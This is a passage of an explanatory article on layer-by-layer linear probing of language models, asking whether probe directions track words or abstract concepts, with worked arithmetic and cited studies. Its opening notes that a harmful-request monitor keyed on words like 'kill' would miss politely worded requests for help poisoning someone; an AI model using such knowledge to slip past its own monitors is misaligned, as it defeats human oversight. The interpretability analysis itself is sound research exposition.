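# Word Identity or Abstract Concept: What Layer-by-Layer Profiles of Language Models Can Show

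## What separates tracking a word from tracking a concept?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of steps, and then predicts the next piece of text. Researchers who study these models' internals often look for a direction in the numbers, a line along which texts with some property (positive sentiment, harmful intent, truth) lie towards one end and texts without it towards the other. To find out how deep in the model the property becomes readable, they train a probe at each step and compare the scores. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input.

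A probe's accuracy sometimes barely changes from layer to layer. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained sentiment probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. They classified every test example correctly at the input, before the model had done any processing, and nearly every one at all later layers. Such a probe may have found a direction for particular words, with "wonderful" at one end and "terrible" at the other, or a direction for approval in general, which would respond just as well to a review that praises a film without using any words of praise. Either would score well on ordinary test data, because people who approve of something mostly use approving words. The difference matters in practice because a monitor for harmful requests that responds to the word "kill" will flag programmers who ask how to kill a process and miss a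 politely worded request for help poisoning someone.

### From text to vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks each token up in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of *d* numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3-8B). This vector is the token's embedding, and researchers count it as layer 0. The embedding doesn't depend on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" gets the same one in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

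Then come the layers proper, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. It computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe it as the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. With *e* for the embedding, *a* for attention outputs and *m* for feed-forward outputs, the vector at position *i* after layer ℓ is

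$$h_i^{(\ell)} = e_i + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{(j)} + m_i^{(j)}\right)$$

The embedding remains a term in the sum at every depth, but the online note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against concluding from this that whatever it carried must still be there at the end. Each layer computes its contribution nonlinearly from the running total, so a change to an early term changes all the later terms too. A later layer can also add a vector that cancels part of the embedding.

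At layer 0, a probe can only use information about individual words, because no token has yet received anything from its neighbours. At layer 10 or layer 20, a probe with the same score might be using that same word information, carried forward, or something the model has computed from the whole sentence.

### Two recipes for a direction

Both recipes start from labelled texts. The researcher runs each text through the model and records one vector *x* for it at a chosen layer. The simpler recipe averages the vectors of each class and subtracts:

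$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where μ₁ is the mean for texts with the property and μ₀ the mean for texts without it. The score of a new text is the dot product *v·x*. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this difference of means to separate true statements from false ones in Meta's Llama 2 models.

The other recipe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

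$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. The resulting weight vector *w* is also a direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that the score depends only on the component of *x* along *w*, so moving *x* any distance at right angles to *w* doesn't change the score.

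The two methods can give different directions, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose positive texts average 2 higher than negative ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so the mean difference is (2, 0). Suppose also that within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The second coordinate can't distinguish the classes by itself, but it can help predict the noise in the first. If each class is normally distributed, the best linear classifier therefore subtracts half the second coordinate from the first. Its direction is (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the mean difference.

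The tilt improves classification, but Marks and Tegmark treat it as a weakness when the aim is to find how the model represents truth, because the tilted direction partly reflects other features that happen to vary in the data. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two extremes in three models, both for classifying texts and for steering, which means adding the direction to the residual stream to change the output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classifying. A model's "sentiment direction" therefore depends on how it is computed, and a claim that it barely changes with depth needs to state the method. Some researchers compute a mean difference and also train a logistic probe. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) does both at every layer to compare reasoning prompts with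 factual-recall prompts. Where the mean difference separates the prompts as well as the probe does, one simple direction describes the separation adequately.

### The layer sweep

A layer sweep fits and scores the same kind of probe at every layer, and the resulting curve of score against layer is a depth profile. Several choices in how the curve is produced can completely change its shape, even though they have nothing to do with the model.

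One choice is how to select or combine token vectors, since a text has a vector for every token and the probe needs one per text. Many researchers use the last token's vector because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last can draw on the whole text. Others average the vectors over all tokens (mean pooling) or take the largest value in each coordinate (max pooling). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal carried by only a few tokens, while taking the maximum preserves it but is sensitive to outliers.

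At layer 0 this choice decides the result. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to tell short texts that imply ambition from texts that do not. At layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token scored close to 50%, no better than a coin toss. A probe on the average of all tokens scored 87%. The algebra accounts for the gap. For a text of *N* tokens,

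$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w \cdot e_i$$

so every vocabulary item has a fixed score, wherever it occurs, and the probe averages those scores. It is a word-counting classifier. The last-token probe at layer 0 gets one word's score, or more often a full stop's. A researcher who saw only the averaged curve would report that ambition is readable from the start, and one who saw only the last-token curve would report that the model builds it up.

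The choice of pooling method matters well beyond layer 0. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 13 datasets. With mean pooling, the best layer was in the early part of the model in 61.1% of runs. With the vector of a special summary token that some models place at the start of the text, it was in the late part in 66.8% of runs. No pooling method is best for every task. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better than max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models, whereas in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* max pooling did best on two of three tasks about company reporting. Even a shift of one token can matter. Marks and Tegmark read their vectors at the full stop because, at the word before it, statements sometimes clustered by that word, so those ending in "China" were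 grouped together whether true or false.

Researchers score a probe on texts held out from its training. If they split the texts at random, the same words appear in both sets. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It trains a probe on examples in one vocabulary and tests it on examples in another, then swaps the two and averages the scores. Its probes also take as input only what each layer adds, instead of the running total. Tsatsos held out whole families of prompts and chose the layer without looking at the test family. Even a split by vocabulary can leave similar words in both sets, though. Leung notes that "glorious" and "wonderful" are different tokens with neighbouring embeddings. A probe that has learned one will tend to classify the other correctly, even without any computation by the layers.

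Researchers often reduce the layer-by-layer curve to its highest point, the "best layer". Henry (2026) argues in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that this discards most of the information. Across 35 models and seven concepts, the separation between classes often had several peaks at different depths.

### Same words, same property

A direction may represent a lexical feature or an abstract one. The value of a lexical feature depends only on which words appear, whatever they mean in context. An abstract feature tracks a property across different wordings, and its value changes when the property changes, even if the wording stays the same. "Word" here means word type, the vocabulary item rather than one occurrence of it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the distinction between word types and their occurrences to measure how much a probe can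 memorise.

Two texts can share their wording, the property, both, or neither, which gives four cases. The contrasting "kill" questions under "Different property" in the table come from XSTest, a public set of prompts that Tsatsos used. The grief example comes from *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), for which Keeman wrote short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it.

| | Same property | Different property |
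|---|---|---|
| **Same words** | "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" Lexical feature: no change. Abstract feature: no change. | "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Lexical feature: no change. Abstract feature: changes. |
| **Different words** | "I was devastated" and a table set for two, one plate untouched, beside a photo and an urn. Lexical feature: changes. Abstract feature: no change. | "I was devastated" and "The shop opens at nine." Lexical feature: changes. Abstract feature: changes. |

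The two accounts make the same predictions in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so only results from the other two cells can favour one account over the other. But most data for finding directions comes from the bottom-right cell, such as glowing reviews contrasted with scathing ones, or harmful requests with recipes. Both accounts predict a perfect score on such data.

The two informative cells are hard to fill because two sentences rarely have exactly the same words. The two "kill" questions share their alarming word, but only one contains "person", so a classifier that had learned a weight for "person" could tell them apart. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) combine both cells in a single item, which has a sentence, a rewording with the same meaning, and a near-copy with a different meaning. A layer passes if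 the sentence and its rewording lie closer together than either does to the near-copy. Failures occurred at all depths of the models, though less often in the later layers.

That test measures distance across the whole vector, however, and a concept direction is one line among thousands of dimensions. The overall distance can follow the wording while a single direction follows the meaning. Keeman's results contain an instance. In four of six models, the vectors clustered more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed. Yet probes on the scenes without emotion words still picked out the right emotion among eight with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.)

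Keeman also found that probes could separate the emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly, or within a thousandth of perfect, and that they reached this level between layers 3 and 6. If that holds up, a probe that succeeds in early layers is not necessarily detecting particular words. But the scenes may still have contained words that signal emotion. Keeman checked them against fixed lists of emotion words, and a classifier trained on the scenes might learn to use "urn" as a cue in place of "grief". A separate check ruled out the possibility that the probe was responding to vivid writing, since 24 detailed but unemotional stories got an average score of 0.04, against 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

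### From one token to a whole situation

The table takes a yes or no answer, but the answer depends on which rewording the tester picks. A feature that covers "glorious" and "wonderful" looks abstract if the tester swaps one word for the other, but lexical if the tester replaces the word with a scene at a kitchen table. A more accurate question is how wide a range of wordings the feature covers.

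The narrowest feature tracks a single token. In the smallest Llama 2 model, Marks and Tegmark saw statements comparing two numbers cluster by whether they contained the token "eighty". A slightly wider feature covers all forms of a word, such as "kill", "killed" and "killing". Detecting these doesn't require a language model. The best text-only classifier in Tsatsos's comparison counted runs of three to five characters, which is enough to catch a shared stem. A still wider feature covers near-synonyms, including words absent from its training data, but a thesaurus lookup could still compute it.

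A topic includes words with dissimilar meanings, such as "coffin", "hymn" and "inheritance". Researchers can easily mistake a topic for an emotion, since sad texts are often about death. Keeman guarded against this by writing texts on three topics for each emotion. The grief texts describe a bereavement, a wrecked career and a failed relationship, so a feature that tracks death would miss most of them.

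Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature between topic and truth that they call "close association", such as the link between "Beijing" and "China". This feature agrees with truth on plain statements about cities, but adding "not" reverses the relationship. A similar feature may explain their finding that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction.

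The broadest concepts are properties of a whole situation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. They changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. At the changed digit, the early layers showed no clear difference along the direction for "terrified". The difference grew in later layers, with the dangerous dose scoring higher. The message contains no frightening words, and an 8 is harmless in most sentences, so the model has to combine the number with the unit and the drug to produce this difference.

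*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures breadth with an abstraction score. Its concepts are translations from one language to another, each represented by 80 word pairs. Each pair yields a vector, and the score is the average cosine over all 3,160 pairings of those vectors. It is 1 if they all point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The score is a useful measure of how far a direction generalises over words, but it does not show that the direction is independent of them. A text's vocabulary very nearly determines its language, so a direction for "French" could score high and still be lexical by the definition above.

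### Abstract features and abstract nouns

The everyday sense of "abstract" is independent of the one used here. Grammar books call "envy" an abstract noun and "dog" a concrete one, according to whether you can touch the thing. A direction for dogs that responds to "the puppy", "der Hund" and a description of a barking animal that is never named is an abstract feature of a concrete thing.

A probe that tracks words is more likely to be mistaken for one that tracks a concept than the reverse. Abdelwahab and colleagues chose ambition, envy, democracy and investigation as examples of "high-level abstract concepts", yet a probe that averages word scores still got 87% on ambition. Word choice may explain this, because the researchers matched the sentence structure within each pair of texts but not the vocabulary. One ambitious text begins "I aim to reach a million followers", where "aim" is a strong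 hint, while its counterpart begins "I need the followers to see this". In 32-sentence stories with ambition in only two sentences, however, a running average over all the words failed to track it, while the score from a probe on the latest token at layer 13 rose when an ambitious sentence arrived and fell again afterwards.

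## Why can a direction appear at the first layer and stay stable?

At layer 0 a probe can only read words, yet some sentiment probes are as accurate there as they are twenty layers later. A researcher may then call the direction stable, which can mean that accuracy stays flat across layers, that the fitted directions keep pointing the same way, or that a probe trained at one layer still works at another. The same activations can pass one of these tests and fail the other two.

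### Accuracy, cosine and transfer

In a layer sweep, the probe at each layer can have a different direction, so a flat accuracy curve shows only that some direction separates the classes at each layer.

To compare the directions themselves, researchers take the cosine between the weight vectors from two layers, *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(w_a, w_b) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_b}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_b\rVert}$$

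A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so 0.2 is weak agreement but far above chance.

To test transfer, researchers fit a probe at one layer, freeze its weights and threshold, and apply it to vectors from another layer.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, made all three measurements on preference. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and converted its choices into a utility score for each task. They then trained linear probes to predict those scores from the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose smoothly to about 0.83 near layer 32. But the probe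 directions fell into two groups, one early and one late. Those from layers 29 to 59 all had cosines of at least 0.5 with each other, while those from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to the later ones. Early probes also predicted poorly when applied to late layers.

Accuracy can stay high despite such a change because many directions in a model may separate the same texts. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues removed the fitted direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. Predictions for tasks on familiar topics barely got worse, but those for topics absent from training collapsed after the first removal. A layer sweep that tests only on familiar topics could therefore find a different direction at each layer without a drop in accuracy.

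Changes of direction also seem to be common. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) computed mean-difference directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Henry divided each model's depth into zones, one around each peak in the separation between classes, and compared the directions at the start and end of each zone. The average cosine between them was 0.285 (an angle of about 73 degrees), and 91.5% of the concept-model pairs were below 0.5. Sampling error probably explains little of this, because two estimates made at the same layer from separate halves of the texts had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. However, that check used the layer where separation was strongest, and estimates at the start of a zone are noisier. The 0.285 average also depends on how the method divides the depth, since a direction has fewer layers in which to rotate in a narrow zone.

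Like *Geometric Evolution Maps*, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that directions rotate across layers. It compares directions for risk-taking in four models. The cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 when they were two layers apart and close to chance when they were eight layers apart. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, was an exception, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even after 14 to 16 layers. Different directions measured at the same layer kept much the same relation to each other because they rotated together. If many features rotate together, word features may well be among them, so rotation is not evidence that a model has turned a word feature into an abstract one.

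A high cosine can also be misleading. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) computes a vector for each concept from the activations at that concept's word, then subtracts the average over 100 baseline words. Without that subtraction, a component common to all the words dominates the cosines and makes unrelated concepts look alike. A difference between two class means doesn't have this problem, because anything the classes have in common cancels.

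Cosine and transfer can also disagree because cosine treats every coordinate equally, however much the data vary along it. Suppose the classes differ by 2 on the first coordinate, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, and don't differ on the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies 97.7% of texts correctly. A probe with weights (1, 3) has a cosine of only 0.32 with the first probe, but if the second coordinate has a spread of only 0.01, the two give almost identical scores and the same accuracy. If the spread is 20 instead, a probe with weights (1, 0.1) has an accuracy of only about 69%, even though its cosine with the first probe is 0.995.

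Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, measured how much this matters in real models. They trained probes on 24 datasets and tested how well each one worked on the others' data. On a group of general language tasks, the ordinary cosine between two probes explained only 6% of the variation in those results. A cosine that takes the variation in the data into account explained at least 93% in every condition:

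$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. Ying and colleagues compared probes from different datasets at the same layer, but the objection to the ordinary cosine also applies to probes from different layers.

### What the layers leave alone

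The residual stream only ever adds, which gives information from the embedding an easy way to survive. Take a direction *v* of length 1. Suppose the embeddings of positive texts average +1 along it and those of negative texts −1, so the class means are 2 apart, and each class is normally distributed with a spread of 0.5. The best threshold is 0, and a text lands on the wrong side only if it falls more than two standard deviations from its class mean in that direction. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations, the accuracy is

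$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(2) = 97.7\%$$

Each layer then adds an update *u* to the embedding *e*. After ℓ layers, the text's score along *v* is

$$v \cdot h^{(\ell)} = v \cdot e + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} v \cdot u_j$$

If every update is at right angles to *v*, every term in the sum is zero and each text keeps its layer 0 score. If the updates also carry no information about the class in other directions, a probe gets 97.7% at layers 1, 10 and 32, even though no layer has processed the concept.

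Updates can also make the classes harder to separate. If they push texts up or down along *v* regardless of class and double the spread to 1, accuracy falls to Φ(1), which is 84.1%. AUROC falls less, from 0.998 to 0.921, according to a formula that Ying and colleagues use. If the layers also double the gap between the class means, accuracy returns to 97.7%. So the accuracy curve can stay flat even when the layers change where texts fall along *v*.

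The three measurements react differently to what the layers add. In this table the last layer differs from the embedding only in the way described:

| What the layers add | New probe at the last layer | Cosine with the layer-0 direction | Layer-0 probe applied at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates at right angles to *v*, unrelated to class | 97.7% | 1 | 97.7% |
| Random amounts along *v* that double the spread | 84.1% | 1 | 84.1% |
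| The same amount, +3, along *v* for every text | 97.7% | 1 | 50% |
| An update that erases the signal along *v* and writes it at right angles | 97.7% | 0 | 50% |

With the constant shift, the old probe fails only because of its threshold. It still ranks the texts as well as before, but they all now lie above zero, so it classifies them all as positive. A researcher would therefore judge the transfer a success by AUROC but a failure by accuracy.

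In high dimensions, an update that has nothing to do with the concept is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to *v*. A random update of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically moves a text by only 1/64 along *v*. Llama-3-8B makes 64 updates, two in each of its 32 layers. If all were random, independent and of length 1, together they would add a spread of about 0.125. This would increase the total spread from 0.5 to 0.515 and lower accuracy from 97.7% to 97.4%. Real updates are neither random nor all the same length, so this calculation illustrates the default case and doesn't predict the result for any particular model.

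The argument works best when the probe averages over all tokens, because the average then includes the embeddings of the telling words at every layer. It works badly for a probe on the last token, because the marker that ends a user's turn has the same embedding in every prompt and so contains nothing about the text at layer 0. The correlation of 0.6 that Gilg and colleagues found at layer 2 must come from information that attention copied from earlier tokens. Henry also used the last token, which may account for some of the rotation, since attention transforms what it copies in different ways at different layers.

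### Layers that have learned nothing

Researchers can check the arithmetic on networks whose layers have random weights and so can't have learned to process the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such a test on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with a probe that predicts where places are located. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized the weights in all the layers above them, 100 times over. The random layers made location harder to read, but the probe still explained about 38% of the variation at the last layer. With the trained layers, it explained somewhat more.

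Information about words can thus pass through a stack of untrained layers, but some of it is lost along the way, so a curve won't necessarily stay at the ceiling. To keep it there, the trained layers must at least avoid overwriting what the embeddings supply, and they may add to it.

A stricter baseline randomises the embeddings as well. Each vocabulary item then has an arbitrary vector, but the same one wherever it occurs, so texts that share words still resemble each other. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies a method for finding interpretable features to three models and to untrained copies of them. The trained models averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and the untrained copies between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the copies' advantage over chance to similarity between input embeddings, which random layers preserve. But the copies produced no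 features that made sense. The best candidate responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied where in a network such word-driven signals appear. They used BLOOM-560M, a 24-layer multilingual model with published versions saved during training. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" or "joy", they collected at least 100 sentences containing the word in that sense and 1,000 sentences for contrast. They ranked the neurons in the feed-forward parts by how well their activations predicted the sense, and recorded which layers the top 500 came from.

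In the network with random weights, which can't have had any concept of an earthquake, the first layer held the most of these "expert" neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank explain this by word overlap, which is all an untrained network can use. The positive sentences for each sense share at least one word by construction. The first layer's lead grew early in training, up to step 1,000. By step 100,000, the early layers still held many expert neurons, but the number fell to a low at layer 10 and peaked twice more in the later layers.

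This baseline concerns single neurons rather than directions, and its first layer is the first one with attention, not the embedding. But it shows that an early signal proves little, because a concept can also be most readable at the start of an untrained model. The later peaks are more informative because they appear only with training.

### Why held-out words don't close the route

A split by vocabulary can leave neighbours such as "wonderful" and "glorious" on opposite sides, and there is a limit to how differently a probe can score them. For a probe with weights *w* and two words with embeddings *e*₁ and *e*₂,

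$$|w \cdot e_1 - w \cdot e_2| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert e_1 - e_2\rVert$$

so words with similar embeddings must get similar scores. If *w* has length 1 and the two embeddings are 0.6 apart, a training word that scores 1 above the threshold guarantees that its neighbour scores at least 0.4 above it.

Embeddings place words with similar meanings close together, because such words occur in similar contexts and training pushes them towards similar vectors. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured how much meaning the embedding table contains on its own. They used the Gemma 3 models, including the 1-billion-parameter size that Leung probed. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel or foolish–wise, they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between their embeddings to get a direction. They then computed the cosine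 similarity between that direction and the embeddings of 301 other words, and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

The scales also overlapped. In all three sizes of Gemma that Kozlowski and colleagues tested, the main axis of variation across the 28 scales ran from bad to good. Words that people rate as kind, healthy or beautiful tend to lie towards the good end. The overlap affects what the models write too. When the researchers moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to call winter kind. A sentiment probe trained on words for quality might therefore classify words for character or health correctly at layer 0, and a researcher might take this broad generalisation for a sign of abstraction.

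A lookup of this kind would have been enough in Leung's experiment with plain sentiment. Leung placed positive and negative adjectives in fixed templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing, and no sentiment word appeared in both sets. The probe scored 1.000 at layer 0 and between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers, a drop of one or two prompts out of 48. Leung concludes that the experiment can't show where the model computes sentiment, because the model doesn't have to compute it for these prompts.

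### "Wonderful" and "not wonderful"

Leung's remedy was to use a label that no single word determines. Each prompt contained an adjective, with or without a negation, and the label was the sentiment of the whole phrase: positive for "wonderful" and "not terrible", negative for "terrible" and "not wonderful". This is an exclusive-or, because the label is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds: the adjective is negative, or there is no negation.

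"Terrible" meets both conditions and "not wonderful" meets neither, so both are negative.

A probe that adds up word scores can't solve this. Let *a* be the score of "wonderful", *b* of "terrible" and *n* of "not", with *c* for everything else. Correct answers on all four combinations require

$$a + c > 0, \qquad b + n + c > 0, \qquad b + c < 0, \qquad a + n + c < 0$$

The two positive conditions add up to *a* + *b* + *n* + 2*c* > 0, and the two negative ones add up to *a* + *b* + *n* + 2*c* < 0, so all four cannot hold at once. Such a probe can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. In practice, logistic regression does worse. When all four combinations are equally common, no single word predicts the label, so training gives every prompt a probability of one half.

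With 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts, Leung found that result at layer 0, where the probe scored 0.500. Probes at the next seven layers scored 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98, and the probe at layer 8 scored 1.000. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance at every layer. A guessing probe's score on 64 prompts has a standard error of about 0.06, so the scores at layers 1 to 3 are weak evidence of a signal. Layer 5, at 0.88, is the first to exceed the highest accuracy that word scores could achieve, which shows that the model has combined the negation with the adjective by then.

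It is less certain what the model has combined the words into. A two-word cue might be enough. Attention can carry information about "not" to the adjective's position, where a feed-forward network can then respond to the pair. A text-only classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words could also learn "not wonderful", but it would fail on adjectives absent from training. Inside the model, however, "not glorious" may lie close to "not wonderful", just as "glorious" lies close to "wonderful" at layer 0. The probe would then be generalising across similar word pairs, which is a small step up from single words. Leung compared the probe with a classifier that counts single tokens, but reports no comparison with one that counts word pairs.

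Other wordings could settle this. "Not only wonderful but unforgettable" contains the same pair of cues but is positive, while "nobody would call it wonderful" is negative without using "not". A feature for net sentiment should classify both phrases correctly, while a feature for "not" near a positive adjective should misclassify both. Leung's experiment is small, uses one model and relies on fixed templates, so it can't distinguish between these features. It does show that the curve can rise when the label depends on a combination of words, even though the curve for plain sentiment is flat in the same model.

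### Several peaks, and some early ones

Most studies of depth use natural-sounding texts in place of Leung's templates, and their curves are seldom as tidy as either of these. In the second version of *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry uses 250 pairs of texts for each concept. Henry doesn't train a probe, and instead computes three quantities at each layer from the activations at the last token. Separation is the distance between the class means divided by the typical scatter within a class:

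$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu_1^{(\ell)} - \mu_0^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1^{(\ell)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances over all coordinates. Coherence is the share of the total variance, with both classes pooled, that lies along the single axis where the activations vary most:

$$C(\ell) = \frac{\lambda_1^{(\ell)}}{\sum_i \lambda_i^{(\ell)}}$$

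where the λ's are the variances along the principal axes and λ₁ is the largest. Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after smoothing over three layers. It is positive where the classes are moving apart.

Separation can fall while accuracy stays the same, so it cannot substitute for accuracy. In the arithmetic above, updates at right angles to *v* left accuracy at 97.7%, but they add scatter in other directions, which *S* includes. If they raise the total variance within each class from 4 to 16, *S* falls from 1 to 0.5 while a probe's accuracy is unchanged. Henry acknowledges that two layers with equal *S* can differ in how well a classifier could separate the texts. Coherence also needs careful interpretation, because the axis of greatest variation may be unrelated to the concept.

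A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around one peak in *S*, bounded by the low points on either side. Together, the zones cover every layer of the model, so every concept has at least one, and only a zone's score indicates how pronounced it is. Henry found an average of 2.2 zones per concept and model. In OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, causation had a faint peak at layer 1, a strong one at layer 4 and another at layer 23. When a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine between the mean-difference directions at the two peaks ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. The cosine expected by chance in these models is about 0.02, so the directions were related but far from identical. Henry leaves open whether they are two separate features or one that rotates gradually.

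Some zones appeared at the very start, mostly for concepts with strong word cues, such as credibility. Henry calls them "embedding" zones, although the data exclude the embedding itself and begin with the output of the first layer, after attention has acted once. Henry's test did not support the prediction, made before the analysis, that the shallow peaks reflect words like "reliable" and "dubious" while the deep ones reflect what the sentence means. If the prediction held, the shallow directions would lie closer than the deep ones to the embeddings of such words. The cosines were about 0.02 at both the shallow and the deep peaks, no better than chance, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.82, from 34 cases).

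This counts against the simplest lexical account, in which the early direction points towards the embeddings of the words that signal the property, but it doesn't rule out a lexical feature. Henry read the activations at the last token, where attention brings a transformed version of the vector for "reliable", so a direction could depend entirely on which words are in the text and still be at right angles to all their embeddings. Henry suggests a similar explanation and proposes other tests, such as blocking attention or tracing the signal to particular positions. The data may also contain word cues, because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the text pairs, and its word choices may differ consistently between texts with and without a property.

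### One flat curve, two kinds of feature

Suppose two models have the same embeddings, with approving words at +1 along *v* and disapproving words at −1. In the first model, no layer changes the value along *v*. In the second, one layer adds −2 along *v* for "not wonderful", which moves the text from +1 to −1, and adds +2 for "not terrible". The models behave identically on reviews without negation, because the second model has nothing to correct. On those reviews, both have 97.7% accuracy at every layer, a cosine of 1 between any two layers, and perfect transfer. But at layer 20, the direction reflects which words appear in the first model and, at least for negation, what the text means in the second.

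The difference would barely show on an ordinary test set. If 2% of the reviews contain a negation that reverses the sentiment, the model that makes no corrections scores 95.8% at every layer, while the other rises from 95.8% to 97.7%. On a test set of 48 prompts, like Leung's for plain sentiment, that rise is about one prompt.

An early, flat profile is therefore equally consistent with a lexical feature and with an abstract feature that usually agrees with the words. High cosines and good transfer make it more likely that the model uses the same direction throughout, but the model can still write new information along that direction. A more direct test would train a probe on plain adjectives at layer 8 and apply it to "not wonderful". Leung trained separate probes for the two tasks and reports no result for applying either probe to the other task.

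## Where in a model's depth are word identity and meaning found?

If a model discarded word identity by layer 10, a direction that probes could still find at layer 20 would have to track something other than word identity, and flat accuracy curves such as Leung's would be easy to interpret. For several years the standard picture was close to this, based mostly on BERT, a model Google released in 2018. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick argued that BERT's layers follow an order from syntax to semantics, like the stages of older language software. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, summarise that period's work as placing surface features and word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. But when Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence for BERT in 2022,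 they argued that depth alone doesn't explain it.

### Concept depth and word cues

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to concepts, training logistic probes on nine datasets at every layer of nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Probe accuracy levelled off in the shallow layers for hate speech and one set of factual claims, CommonClaim, and by the middle layers for film reviews, sarcasm and statements about where cities are. CounterFact, another set of factual claims, needed deeper layers and still gave lower accuracy. They concluded that simple concepts emerge in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.

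The conclusion is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes do well on it at shallow or middle depth, and complex if probes do well only in deep layers or not at all. They also measured difficulty by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer each item directly. It got 94% of one set of film reviews right but only 51% of a set of puzzles about coin flips. The two measures don't always agree. The model got just 56% of CommonClaim right, the third-worst result of the nine datasets, yet CommonClaim counts as easy by the probe measure. Also, probes on the two reasoning datasets, which Jin and colleagues class as complex, were most accurate in the middle layers, not the deepest ones.

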